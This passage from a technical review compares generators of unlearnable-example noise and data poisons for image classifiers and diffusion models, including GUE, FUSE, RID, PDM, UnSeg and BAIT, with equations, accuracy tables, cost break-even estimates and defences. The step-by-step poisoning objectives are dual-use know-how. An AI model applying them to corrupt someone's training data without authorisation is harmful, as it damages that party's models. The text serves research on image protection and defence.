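The victim's response can be any weights whose training loss is within a small margin η of the minimum, and the theorem evaluates each perturbation at the response that helps the attacker least. This makes the result more realistic, since two training runs on the same data rarely end at the same weights.

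The theorem guarantees that a best perturbation exists, rather than an endless sequence of slightly better ones, but it doesn't show how much damage that perturbation does or how to find it. The proof considers every perturbation of the training set within the bound, so a particular generator network may be unable to produce the best one. Liu and colleagues add that the equilibrium is the most powerful attack possible when the loss is based on the gap between the right class and its strongest rival. That statement covers only victims from the assumed family of networks, and GUE itself trains with a different loss.

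GUE searches for the equilibrium with BOME, the solver without second derivatives from the injection experiments. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, replace the requirement that the victim has finished training with a measure of how far it still has to go. For a generator θ and surrogate weights w, each round works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the surrogate for ten steps on the perturbed images, giving weights w_T.
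2. Compute the gap q = L(perturbed images, w) − L(perturbed images, w_T). A large gap means that w is far from where training would take it.
3. Move w in a direction that raises the clean loss and also shrinks the gap.
4. Move θ in a direction that shrinks the gap.

The updates are

w ← w − β · (∇J + λ · ∂q/∂w)

θ ← θ − β · λ · ∂q/∂θ

where J is the attacker's cost, which falls as the clean loss rises, and β is the step size. The program recomputes λ in every round and makes it just large enough for the gap to shrink at a set rate. It treats w_T as a constant, so it never has to differentiate through the ten training steps.

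The surrogate therefore moves towards weights that perform badly on clean images. Meanwhile, to shrink the gap, the generator changes the training data so that the training loss is lower at those harmful weights and higher at the weights that ordinary training would approach. Gradient Canceling works similarly, but it chooses the harmful weights in advance, whereas GUE searches for the weights and the noise together.

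Ye and colleagues prove that BOME approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, under assumptions about how smooth and well-behaved the losses are. A stationary point can be much worse than the best solution. Their bound on the remaining error also includes a term that disappears only as the number of inner training steps grows, and GUE uses ten. There is therefore no guarantee that the trained generator reaches the equilibrium in the theorem.

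The choice of clean loss mattered in practice. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises it can keep raising it indefinitely by making the victim more confident in its errors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its gradients were about a hundred times as large as those of the loss they replaced it with, and they diverged. Capping the gradients did not stabilise training.

The replacement loss is the logarithm of the smallest probability that the victim gives to any wrong class. With ten classes, its maximum is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, reached when the victim gives each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 1/9 and the right class zero. Raising the replacement loss also forces up the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If every wrong class has a probability of at least 0.11, the right class has at most 0.01, and that loss is at least 4.6.

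GUE lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 92.36% to 13.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.59% to 8.35% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed low throughout the victim's training, without the early peak that Liu and colleagues saw with the other methods they tested.

### FUSE

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *FUSE*, the newest of the four generators, to put the shortcut in every part of an image's frequency spectrum. They found that earlier noise acts mainly through high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture, rather than low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradual changes in colour. Blurring an image can therefore remove much of the noise's effect.

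FUSE returns to the error-minimising objective, with a generator in place of separate noise for each image and a surrogate that trains alongside it. The surrogate takes ten training steps on perturbed images. The generator then goes through the training images and lowers a loss with four parts:

L = L_mask − H + L_guide + 0.5 · L_struct

L_mask is the surrogate's ordinary classification loss, computed on perturbed images after a randomly chosen band of frequencies has been removed. The program splits each image into frequencies with a Fourier transform, deletes the band and reassembles the rest. Because the deleted band is random, the generator cannot rely on any single band to reveal the class.

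H measures how evenly the perturbation's energy is spread. If P(u, v) is the share of the energy at one frequency, then

H = −Σ P(u, v) · ln P(u, v)

H is 0 when all the energy is at one frequency. For a single colour channel of 32 by 32 pixels, it reaches its maximum of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 when the energy is equal at every frequency. The full loss subtracts H, so minimizing it trains the generator to spread the noise across frequencies.

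The remaining parts link the two halves of the spectrum, a technique Cai and colleagues call cross-band guidance. For L_guide, the surrogate classifies the high-frequency half of the perturbed image, and its prediction becomes the target for the low-frequency half. High-frequency noise usually affects a classifier more strongly, so this trains the low-frequency noise to have the same effect. L_struct works in the other direction. It measures how similar each half is to the same half of the clean image and trains the high-frequency half to be as similar as the low-frequency half, which limits visible distortion.

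ResNet-18 scored 9.41% on CIFAR-10 after training on FUSE's images, compared with 94.66% after training on clean data. On CIFAR-100 it scored 1.10%, close to the 1% expected from random guessing.

Random masking and cross-band guidance contribute little to these figures. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 11.13% without the masking and 11.50% without the guidance. They matter when someone filters the images first. Removing the masking then raised accuracy from 10.13% to 57.35%. On unfiltered images, an error-minimising generator trained together with its surrogate seems to be enough.

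### Strength compared with optimising each image

Liu and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 to test three generators and two methods that optimise each image separately. In their table, TAP is error-maximising noise aimed at a chosen wrong class.

| Method | How it makes the noise | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.36% | 70.59% |
| Error-minimising noise | direct optimisation | 10.16% | 1.90% |
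| GUE | generator | 13.25% | 8.35% |
| TAP | direct optimisation | 20.28% | 15.40% |
| DeepConfuse | generator | 22.74% | 25.73% |
| ShortcutGen | generator | 24.42% | 8.62% |

Error-minimising noise beat the best generator, GUE, by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100 in the same table, so GUE had not found the most damaging perturbation its theorem allows. But GUE did more damage than TAP on both datasets, so optimising each image separately doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues found the reverse, measuring 12.04% for GUE and 24.17% for error-minimising noise.

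A generator is likely to be somewhat weaker than direct optimisation. On CIFAR-10, direct optimisation can set 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, values independently, and it uses every label. A generator has to produce all of those values from one set of weights and infer each image's class from the image itself. If it infers the wrong class, it may add that class's pattern and make the shortcut less reliable.

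FUSE's 9.41% suggests that these limits need not weaken the attack much. Its generator has only about 90,000 weights, which can be enough because a shortcut is simple. One fixed pattern for each of ten classes takes only 30,720 numbers, and beyond that the generator mostly has to recognise the class.

FUSE beats GUE partly because it uses a different kind of noise. Cai and colleagues describe FUSE's noise as class-wise, with similar patterns for all images of a class, and GUE's as sample-wise. Huang and colleagues found that, with the same basic method, class-wise noise can lower accuracy by several points more than sample-wise noise. FUSE's lead over error-minimising noise is too small to matter, because the victim's accuracies of 9.41% and 10.16% are both about what it would score by guessing.

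The methods differ more under a tighter perturbation bound. At 4/255, half the usual bound, FUSE reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.43%, and at 2/255 to 11.00%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reports 23.79% at 4/255 for its version with chosen wrong classes and 40.14% for the version without them. These results come from two papers and again compare class-wise noise with separate noise for each image, but the gap is much larger than the few points separating the leading methods at 8/255.

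## When does training a generator save time?

A trained generator can perturb all of CIFAR-10 in seconds, but training it takes anything from minutes to days. It saves time only if enough images share that cost. Let T_train be the time to train the generator, t_gen the time it then takes per image, and t_opt the time per image for a method that optimises the noise without a generator. The total time for n images is

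- with a generator: T_train + n · t_gen
- without one: n · t_opt

The two are equal at

n = T_train / (t_opt − t_gen)

The generator saves time only if it is used for more images than this break-even number. For example, a generator that takes an hour to train and cuts the time per image from one second of optimisation to a tenth of a second breaks even at 4,000 images. Reported speed-ups usually exclude T_train. The factor of 239 for the first poison generator appears to exclude it, whereas TGDA's 162 hours against ResNet-18 are almost all training time.

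### Training times since 2019

Van Vlijmen and colleagues timed the training of DeepConfuse and their own ShortcutGen on CIFAR-10, using the same GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. DeepConfuse took 10 days, or about half an hour for each of its 500 simulated training runs. The basic version of ShortcutGen took 2 hours, and the version with augmentation took 2.5 hours. The most damaging version merges the noise from both generators, so both must be trained, which takes about 4.5 hours.

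Training time also differs widely between GUE and FUSE. On an L40S, a newer card, Cai and colleagues measured 321.10 seconds for one training pass over the 50,000 images with GUE and 21.24 seconds with FUSE. GUE is slower partly because it trains a copy of its surrogate before every update. Its generator is also much larger, with 7.8 million weights compared with FUSE's 90,000.

FUSE trains for 50 passes over CIFAR-10, which takes about 18 minutes. GUE would need about 4.5 hours for the same number of passes. After training, GUE takes 0.194 milliseconds to perturb an image and FUSE takes 0.004, so perturbing the whole dataset takes about 10 seconds with GUE and 0.2 seconds with FUSE. For both methods, the generation time t_gen is negligible compared with the training time.

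Cai and colleagues list 21.24 seconds per pass for training FUSE on both CIFAR-10 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes, which holds far more images, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. But even if FUSE took ten times as long on CIFAR-10 as listed, it would finish training in three hours.

### Break-even on CIFAR-10

MI-UE, by Zhu and colleagues, is a strong method without a generator to compare these times with. It adjusts the noise on each image so that a surrogate's internal features become nearly the same for all images of a class. It makes 100 passes over the images, with ten small adjustments per image in each pass, and trains the surrogate alongside. This takes about 3.6 hours on one A800 card, or 0.26 seconds per image. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images has 9.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

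For GUE and FUSE, with times in seconds, break-even is then

- GUE: 16,055 / (0.2592 − 0.0002) ≈ 62,000 images
- FUSE: 1,062 / (0.2592 − 0.000004) ≈ 4,100 images

The table extends the calculation to the older generators, ignoring their generation time.

| Generator | Card | Training time | Break-even against MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | RTX 2080 Ti | 10 days | 3.3 million images |
| ShortcutGen, basic | RTX 2080 Ti | 2 hours | 28,000 |
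| ShortcutGen, with augmentation | RTX 2080 Ti | 2.5 hours | 35,000 |
| ShortcutGen, both combined | RTX 2080 Ti | 4.5 hours | 63,000 |
| GUE | L40S | 4.5 hours | 62,000 |
| FUSE | L40S | 18 minutes | 4,100 |

These numbers are rough because the GPUs differ. The RTX 2080 Ti is the oldest of the three, so a newer GPU would lower the break-even point for DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen. GUE's 4.5 hours and MI-UE's 3.6 hours are close enough that running both on the same GPU could reverse their order. FUSE trains in a twelfth of MI-UE's time, which is probably too large a gap to be due to hardware alone.

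FUSE saves time because what its generator learns from some images applies to the others. MI-UE adjusts each image 1,000 times, while FUSE's generator processes each image only about 50 times during training.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so GUE would have to perturb at least 12,000 more to break even on the dataset it was built for. The break-even formula also treats T_train as fixed, although these generators train on the same images they later perturb. If training time instead grows in proportion to the collection, an owner who trains a new generator for every collection spends about 0.02 seconds per image with FUSE and 0.32 with GUE. There is then no break-even number, because FUSE is faster than MI-UE for a collection of any size and GUE is slower.

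MI-UE's time also depends on how many passes are chosen. With 50 passes instead of 100, it still lowered accuracy to 10.25%, further than GUE does. Halving the passes also doubles GUE's break-even point to about 124,000 images. With 20 passes, which take about 43 minutes, accuracy was 15.39%. Zhu and colleagues put the time for ordinary error-minimising noise at about two thirds of MI-UE's, which would be 2.4 hours when compared with the 100-pass run.

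Larger images make optimisation much slower. MI-UE took about 45 hours for 100 ImageNet classes, though cutting the passes from 50 to 15 weakened the attack only slightly, raising the victim's accuracy from 1.03% to 1.95%.

### Noise from a formula

Training a generator cannot save time over a method that already takes almost no time. Earlier sections described two such methods. Yu and colleagues' linearly separable perturbations are random class patterns, and autoregressive noise computes pixels with a different rule for each class.

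In Cai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 13.54% accuracy after training on linearly separable perturbations and 11.75% on autoregressive noise, compared with 13.25% for GUE and 9.41% for FUSE. A data owner who only wants to ruin ordinary training on CIFAR-10 therefore has little reason to train a generator.

The case for a generator is somewhat better on CIFAR-100, where FUSE lowered accuracy to 1.10% and linearly separable perturbations lowered it to 9.00%. But GUE, also a trained generator, lowered it only to 8.35% in the same tests. Zhu and colleagues measured CIFAR-100 accuracy of 22.79% with GUE and 6.19% with autoregressive noise, so the formula-based noise did clearly more damage than the trained generator. On CIFAR-10 they found the reverse, with accuracy of 12.04% for GUE and 17.41% for autoregressive noise.

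Unlike the formulas, a trained generator needs no labels. This helps with a large mixed collection, but not when someone is protecting photographs of themselves, which all belong to one class.

A single class is harder to protect, however. Zhu and colleagues perturbed only one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and measured the victim's accuracy on that class. It was 88% with clean data, 90% with formula-based autoregressive noise and 86% with the GUE generator, so neither method gave any real protection. MI-UE, which takes hours more optimisation than either, lowered the accuracy to 1%.

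Training can also make noise harder to remove or ignore. After a filter removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy recovered to 54.16% with linearly separable perturbations and 41.97% with GUE, but only to 10.13% with FUSE, whose training includes such filtering. The effectiveness of autoregressive noise depends heavily on the victim model's design. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, reached 73.33% accuracy when trained on images with this noise, but only 13.30% when trained on GUE's images.

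### Images that arrive one at a time

Someone who posts a photograph cares about the wait for that photograph, not the total time for 50,000. With a generator, most of the computation happens in advance, and a company can train it once for all its users. A generator can therefore be worth having even if no single user processes enough photographs to reach the break-even number.

MI-UE's 0.26 seconds per image is an average over one long run, not the time an owner would wait to perturb a single new photograph. Its loss compares the images in a batch with one another, and its surrogate trains on the whole collection. For a new photograph, the owner would have to repeat the run or adjust the photograph alone against a saved surrogate, which might work less well. Error-maximising noise suits this situation better because its fixed surrogate lets the owner perturb each new image separately.

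Formulas are even faster when the label is known. But they were designed to spoil classifier training, and many owners now worry about a different use of their pictures.

### Protecting pictures from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Anyone can fine-tune such a model on a handful of photographs or paintings to imitate a particular person or artist. Protection tools perturb each picture before its owner publishes it, so that a model fine-tuned on it produces poor imitations. Most of these tools optimise the perturbation for each picture separately, and t_opt is much higher than on CIFAR-10 because the optimisation runs through a large diffusion model.

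RID, which Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Protecting your portraits*, replaces this optimisation with one pass through a network. The network learns to raise the diffusion model's loss by training on 70,000 photographs of faces. RID takes 0.12 seconds per image on an A100 GPU and 1.1 seconds on a CPU. Guo and colleagues report that Anti-DreamBooth and AdvDM take more than 500 seconds but score slightly better than RID.

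To reduce visible grid patterns, Guo and colleagues also train RID's network to imitate 7,000 perturbations that they first compute with Anti-DreamBooth. At 500 seconds each, these would take about 40 days on one GPU. RID therefore cannot save time over Anti-DreamBooth until it has perturbed more than 7,000 images, however fast the network itself trains.

FastProtect takes less time per picture than RID and doesn't use a generator network. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which optimises a small set of perturbations in advance. For each new picture, it picks the stored perturbation that suits the content and weakens it where people would notice it most. This takes 0.04 seconds on an A100 and 2.9 seconds on a laptop processor. PhotoGuard, the fastest of the slower methods tested, takes 7 and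 370 seconds. Preparing the stored perturbations takes 12 hours, so FastProtect saves time over PhotoGuard only after about 6,200 pictures on the A100.

At the same perturbation bound, FastProtect protects images somewhat less than PhotoGuard, but its noise is also less visible. Ahn and colleagues measure protection by how far the imitations differ statistically from genuine pictures, with higher scores meaning worse imitations. On faces, FastProtect scored 308.9 and PhotoGuard 371.1. On paintings, they scored 348.0 and 377.4. When Ahn and colleagues adjusted the bounds to give similar protection, FastProtect's noise was still less visible than PhotoGuard's on faces, objects and cartoons, but about equally visible on paintings.

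Speed-ups reported in this field depend heavily on whose timing of the slower method is used. Guo and colleagues report more than 500 seconds per image for AdvDM on an A100, while Ahn and colleagues report 35 seconds, also on an A100. With the lower figure, RID would be about 290 times as fast as AdvDM instead of more than 4,000 times as fast.

In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) timed their own generator, PDM, alongside RID and eight slower methods on one RTX 5090. The table gives a selection of the results. The face score measures how closely the imitations resemble the person, and images without a detectable face count as failures. The style score measures resemblance to an artist's work. Lower scores mean better protection.

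| Method | Seconds per image | Face score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| RID | 0.26 | 0.362 | 0.374 |
| PDM | 1.04 | 0.061 | 0.156 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.27 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| AdvDM | 11.10 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.36 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| MetaCloak | 1,666.56 | 0.331 | 0.330 |

RID was faster than Anti-DreamBooth but protected much less, lowering the face score by 18% compared with 30%. (RID was trained only on faces, so its style score is not a fair test.) But slower methods do not always protect better. PhotoGuard lowered the face score by 66% in a small fraction of the time MetaCloak took to lower it by 25%.

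PDM is a small diffusion model that builds up a perturbation over 50 steps rather than in one pass. Park and colleagues first compute 10,000 perturbations with their own slow method and train PDM to imitate them. They then train it further to improve the protection directly. PDM's noise was more visible than that of the other methods in the table, but a weakened version whose noise was less visible than PhotoGuard's still had a face score of 0.084.

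The slow method that PDM imitates takes 10.40 seconds per image. Training PDM takes about 34 hours of computing on one card, or 122,400 seconds, so break-even is

122,400 / (10.40 − 1.04) ≈ 13,000 images

This break-even point is probably too low for an owner with a large collection. Park and colleagues timed both methods on one image at a time, but they made their 10,000 training perturbations at about 6 seconds each, presumably by processing many images together. Those perturbations took 150 steps on average. At the same rate, the slow method's usual 100 steps would take about 4 seconds per image, and PDM would break even at 30,000 images or more. Few people have that many photographs to protect, but a website protecting its users' uploads could reach that number quickly.

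PDM protects almost as well as the slow method. On a smaller set of ten people and ten artists, PDM had a face score of 0.070 and a style score of 0.145, compared with 0.069 and 0.157 for the slow method. When Park and colleagues trained the same network to produce the noise in a single pass, the style score rose to 0.228, which means weaker protection. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from using only one pass, not from using a generator. PDM may not need all 50 steps, since with five steps it took 0.16 seconds and still protected better than all nine existing methods in the comparison.

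Fast and slow methods can also be combined. Ahn and colleagues used FastProtect's output as the starting point for PhotoGuard's optimisation. PhotoGuard alone needed 100 steps to match the protection FastProtect gave immediately, while the combination levelled off at clearly stronger protection after 25 steps.

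## Does a generator work on images and models it was not trained on?

A generator can save more time than its training took only if it keeps working on new images, and Liu and colleagues designed GUE for datasets that keep growing. A trained generator works well on new pictures of familiar classes and against victim models that start from random weights, but much less well on unfamiliar datasets and against victim models already trained on other data.

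### The amortisation gap

Training a network to predict the solutions of many similar optimisation problems is called amortised optimisation, because it spreads the computation across all of them. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short probabilistic code. A trained network finds the codes for a batch of 1,024 MNIST images in 0.4 milliseconds, whereas optimising them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

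The drawback is that one set of weights has to serve every input. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the resulting loss of quality the amortisation gap. For a generator G and a loss L that it should minimise,

amortisation gap = average of L(G(x), x) − average of L(y\*(x), x)

where y\*(x) is the best output for the input x, found by optimising for that input alone.

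Suppose the ideal outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 9, but the generator's outputs must lie on a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error gives 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67. Every output is slightly wrong, although each would be easy to get right separately. The gap is the average squared error of 0.22, compared with 0 for the ideal outputs.

New inputs add a second source of error. If the pattern continues, the ideal output for the input 4 is 16, but the line gives 12.67. A more flexible generator might do worse. The curve x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through all three ideal points, yet it gives 22 for the input 4.

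Experiments on variational autoencoders show both effects. Cremer's team found that the gap was larger on harder images and that a larger network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 units of log-likelihood on Fashion-MNIST. But according to *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), a network with too much capacity generalises worse. Another remedy, described in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018), is to refine the network's output for each example. The combination of FastProtect and PhotoGuard in the previous section works this way.

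GUE and error-minimising noise have different objectives, so the difference in their strength doesn't measure the amortisation gap. PDM gives a cleaner comparison because it learns to imitate a slow method, and it protects faces almost as well as that method does. Poison generators may also have an easier task than the straight line, because no image has a single ideal output. Any pattern that reliably distinguishes one class from the others can serve as a shortcut, so the generator can use one that it is able to produce.

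### New images of familiar classes

Liu's team trained GUE on random portions of CIFAR-10 and used each resulting generator to perturb the whole training set. A generator trained on 60% of the images still lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to about 20%, compared with 13.25% for one trained on all of them. DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen generalised much worse in the same test.

The generator was not trained on 20,000 of the images it perturbed. If its noise had failed on them, they would have had much the same effect as clean images, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on a dataset with 40% clean images gave 91.90% accuracy. The noise therefore worked on most of the new images.

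However, the new images came from the same collection and the same ten classes as the training images. A generator that has learned to recognise birds can add its bird pattern to a new image of a bird, but it has no pattern for a class that was not in its training data.

### Unfamiliar datasets

Van Vlijmen and colleagues tested this harder case by applying generators trained on CIFAR-10 to MNIST and to a subset of ImageNet. The table gives ResNet-18's final accuracy.

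| Generator, trained on CIFAR-10 | MNIST | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 100.00% | 89.60% |
| DeepConfuse | 97.39% | 84.40% |
| ShortcutGen, basic | 95.91% | 83.60% |
| ShortcutGen, with augmentation | 99.03% | 84.80% |
| ShortcutGen, both combined | 86.59% | 85.40% |

The combined version of ShortcutGen, which had reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.42%, lowered accuracy by only 13 points on MNIST and 4 on the ImageNet subset. Even the MNIST result overstates the protection, because the victim model reached 97.55% during training, and a trainer who saved the best model would have lost almost no accuracy.

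Van Vlijmen's team plotted the generator's internal features to find out why. CIFAR-10's classes formed fully separate groups, MNIST's overlapped somewhat, and ImageNet's overlapped more. If a generator cannot distinguish two classes, it cannot give them different patterns, so the victim model has no shortcut to learn.

An owner can also reuse existing noise instead of a generator. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds perturbations computed for one dataset to the images of another, with a rule for choosing which perturbation each image gets. This avoids the problem of recognising new classes, but the owner presumably needs the labels to match perturbations to classes.

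### Generators meant to be universal

A more ambitious approach starts from a network that already recognises a wide range of objects. *UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Its generator builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 11 million images. The generator keeps SAM's weights fixed and adds a small trainable part that turns SAM's image features into noise.

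The generator trains with the error-minimising objective on 44,320 images covering more than 1,000 kinds of object. At first the noise lowered the surrogate's loss so quickly that the surrogate hardly learned anything. Training with a smaller perturbation bound and restoring the full bound when protecting images solved this. On the Pascal VOC dataset, the change cut the overlap between the victim's predicted regions and the true ones from about 20% to about 7%, compared with 70.6% after clean training.

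UnSeg then worked on other datasets without retraining:

| Dataset and task | Score after clean training | Score after UnSeg |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday scenes, outlining objects | 43.7 | 4.0 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes, labelling all regions | 62.1 | 5.7 |
| ADE20K, varied scenes, labelling all regions | 39.7 | 11.7 |
| COCO, detecting objects with boxes | 48.7 | 6.1 |

The last row is the most surprising, because the generator was trained for segmentation and the victim model was an object detector. UnSeg also lowered scores on satellite and medical images.

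These results are far better than ShortcutGen's, but the generator is also given more information. Its user supplies a mask marking the object to protect, so the noise can reveal where an object is even if the generator has never seen that kind of object. In the experiments the masks came from the datasets' own annotations, which someone posting a personal photograph wouldn't have. Protection was also weaker when only some classes were perturbed, with the score for birds falling only from 84.4% to 58.6%.

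Training UnSeg takes about 10 hours on eight graphics cards, and methods that need no training sometimes do about as well. On ADE20K, CUDA, which applies a different filter to each class, lowered the score to 10.7, slightly below UnSeg's 11.7. On Cityscapes, CUDA lowered it only to 51.6, so UnSeg was much more consistent across the two datasets.

Evidence for other universal generators is thinner or less favourable. *Segue* (2023) uses a generator to protect face photographs and reports good transfer across datasets and models, at up to 1,000 times the speed of most existing methods. That factor is a best case, like the 239 for the first poison generator. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested One for All, a 2024 generator that uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Four networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images poisoned by One for All reached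 accuracies of 25% to 49%, compared with 13% to 24% for GUE. An amortisation gap would explain why a generator built for many datasets does worse on one of them, but the two generators also differ in design.

Most of this work concerns images. According to *MUGEN* (2026), which makes unlearnable examples from graphs, two earlier methods designed to transfer rely on text descriptions of the classes and were tested mainly on vision tasks.

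### Victims with a different architecture

A protector rarely knows which network a trainer will use. GUE trains its generator against ResNet-18, but Liu's team found that the generator lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 12.97% and 14.68% on five networks, including ResNet-18. The range was 20.56% to 29.02% for DeepConfuse and 12.32% to 25.09% for ShortcutGen.

All five are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Cai and colleagues added less similar designs. ViT and Swin-T are transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another, and MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. ResNet-18 was the surrogate throughout.

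| Victim model | Error-minimising noise | GUE | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.90% | 12.97% | 11.39% |
| VGG-11 | 29.30% | 13.72% | 11.67% |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.60% | 13.71% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt | 15.39% | 23.66% | 10.06% |
| ViT | 24.37% | 16.77% | 10.87% |
| Swin-T | 24.22% | 18.64% | 15.52% |
| MLP-Mixer | 11.71% | 25.28% | 10.11% |

FUSE kept accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing on every model except Swin-T. GUE was weaker on the newer designs but still removed most of the accuracy. Its first three figures exactly match those Liu's team published, but Liu's team reported the second for VGG16, not VGG-11. Li's team measured 23.89% for GUE on VGG-11, so the table probably overstates GUE's strength on that model.

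Cai's team also trained the generators directly against some of these victims, which shows how much the attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. For ViT, FUSE reached 10.07% with a matching surrogate and 10.87% with ResNet-18, while GUE reached 12.75% and 16.77%, respectively. In these tests, a wrong guess about the architecture weakens the attack by at most a few points, probably because very different networks can learn the same simple patterns when trained from scratch.

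### Victims that have already learned from other data

Many trainers start with a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a large dataset, and fine-tune it on new images. Cai's team tried this with CLIP on CIFAR-10, updating only the last block of the image network and the pooling layer after it. Accuracy was 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images, 89.69% with GUE's images (0.83 points lower) and 86.24% with FUSE's (4.28 points lower).

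The protection was even weaker than these small losses suggest, because CLIP already scored 79.21% before any fine-tuning. Training on FUSE's supposedly unlearnable images raised that score by 7 points, compared with 11 for clean images.

Li's team found the same weakness in ordinary classifiers. They fine-tuned all the layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. BAIT, in the last column, is their own method.

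| Victim model | Clean data, pretrained | GUE, from scratch | GUE, pretrained | One for All, pretrained | BAIT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 13.25% | 23.17% | 65.70% | 14.40% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48% | 12.97% | 71.42% | 72.81% | 14.82% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% | 23.89% | 45.77% | 50.80% | 22.14% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17% | 13.71% | 72.31% | 74.89% | 20.32% |

On CIFAR-100, GUE hardly affected the pretrained ResNet-18, which reached 54.09% accuracy compared with 55.73% on clean data. As Li's team replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, the noise regained its effect. A pretrained network already has features that help predict the label, so the noise is no longer so much easier to learn than the image.

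*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examined fine-tuning with the early layers' pretrained weights frozen. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy with GUE's images rose from 13.62% when trained from scratch to 55.29% with frozen early layers. With images from VTG, a generator designed to transfer between architectures and image sizes, accuracy rose from 16.58% to 63.51%.

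Wang's team traced the failure to the first layers of the network. In a network trained from scratch, the noise changed the features more with each layer. In the frozen layers, the features of a perturbed image stayed almost identical to those of the clean one, with a similarity above 0.98. Pretrained early layers respond mainly to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. Most of the noise lies at middle and high frequencies, so little of it reaches the layers that are still learning.

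Both 2026 papers show that pretraining weakens generated noise, but their results differ on how much. With ResNet-50 and GUE, Li's team measured 71.42% when all layers could change, while Wang's team measured 41.90% with the early layers frozen. Freezing should have made the noise less effective, so other differences between the two set-ups must matter a great deal.

One response is to make the noise with a pretrained surrogate. Li's team tried this with error-minimising noise, but the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. Wang's team did better by also choosing which of the surrogate's layers to freeze. Their noise held accuracy to 28% when the victim had the same pretrained weights as the surrogate, but accuracy was 45% or more with other weights. A protector who can't predict which pretrained model a trainer will download gets only the weaker result. UnSeg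 lowered the scores of two segmentation models with frozen SAM weights, but its generator is also built from SAM, so this didn't test it against an unfamiliar model.

BAIT changes the objective as well as the surrogate. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train a pretrained surrogate on images that carry the noise of their own class, with the correct labels.
2. Add the noise of a different class to each image, and adjust that noise so that the surrogate predicts the noise's class instead of the image's.

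The noise for "ship" must therefore make the surrogate classify a picture of a bird as a ship. It has to become strong enough to override what the pretrained network recognises, because a pattern that merely fits the picture won't change the classification. In the first stage, the wrong class is the one the surrogate rates most likely. In the second it is random, and in the third it is the least likely. Using only the first stage left ResNet-18 at 23.68%, compared with 14.40% for all three.

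BAIT loses some of the benefit of using a generator because it averages the generator's outputs into one fixed pattern per class. The owner therefore has to know the class of each new photograph, and the noise is easier to remove, as with other class-wise noise.

Wang's team propose a different remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage. It trains a surrogate's early layers to respond to perturbed images much as a pretrained reference model responds to clean ones, then adjusts the noise against that surrogate. With frozen early layers pretrained on ImageNet, this lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, compared with 55.29% for GUE. The published algorithm optimises the noise separately for each image, so it has no generator to reuse on new images.

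## Can a defender detect or undo generated poisons?

Defenders can usually undo most of the damage from generated noise, often by compressing the images before training. GUE's noise cuts ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 12%, but at least five defences raise it back above 80%. FUSE resists most of the same defences, according to its own developers. Detection is easiest when an attacker injects mislabelled samples, and harder when every label is correct.

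### Monitoring the loss

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector for models that keep training on incoming data. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on trusted data. Choose a loss threshold and a warning limit, and set the warning count to zero.
2. Run each incoming sample through the model and compute the loss for the label it came with.
3. If the loss is above the threshold, add one to the warning count.
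4. When the count passes the limit, measure the model's accuracy on trusted validation images.
5. If the accuracy is abnormal, raise an alarm. Otherwise, reset the count to zero and continue.

Training already computes the loss of every sample, so the first three steps add almost no work. The slower accuracy check runs only after enough warnings.

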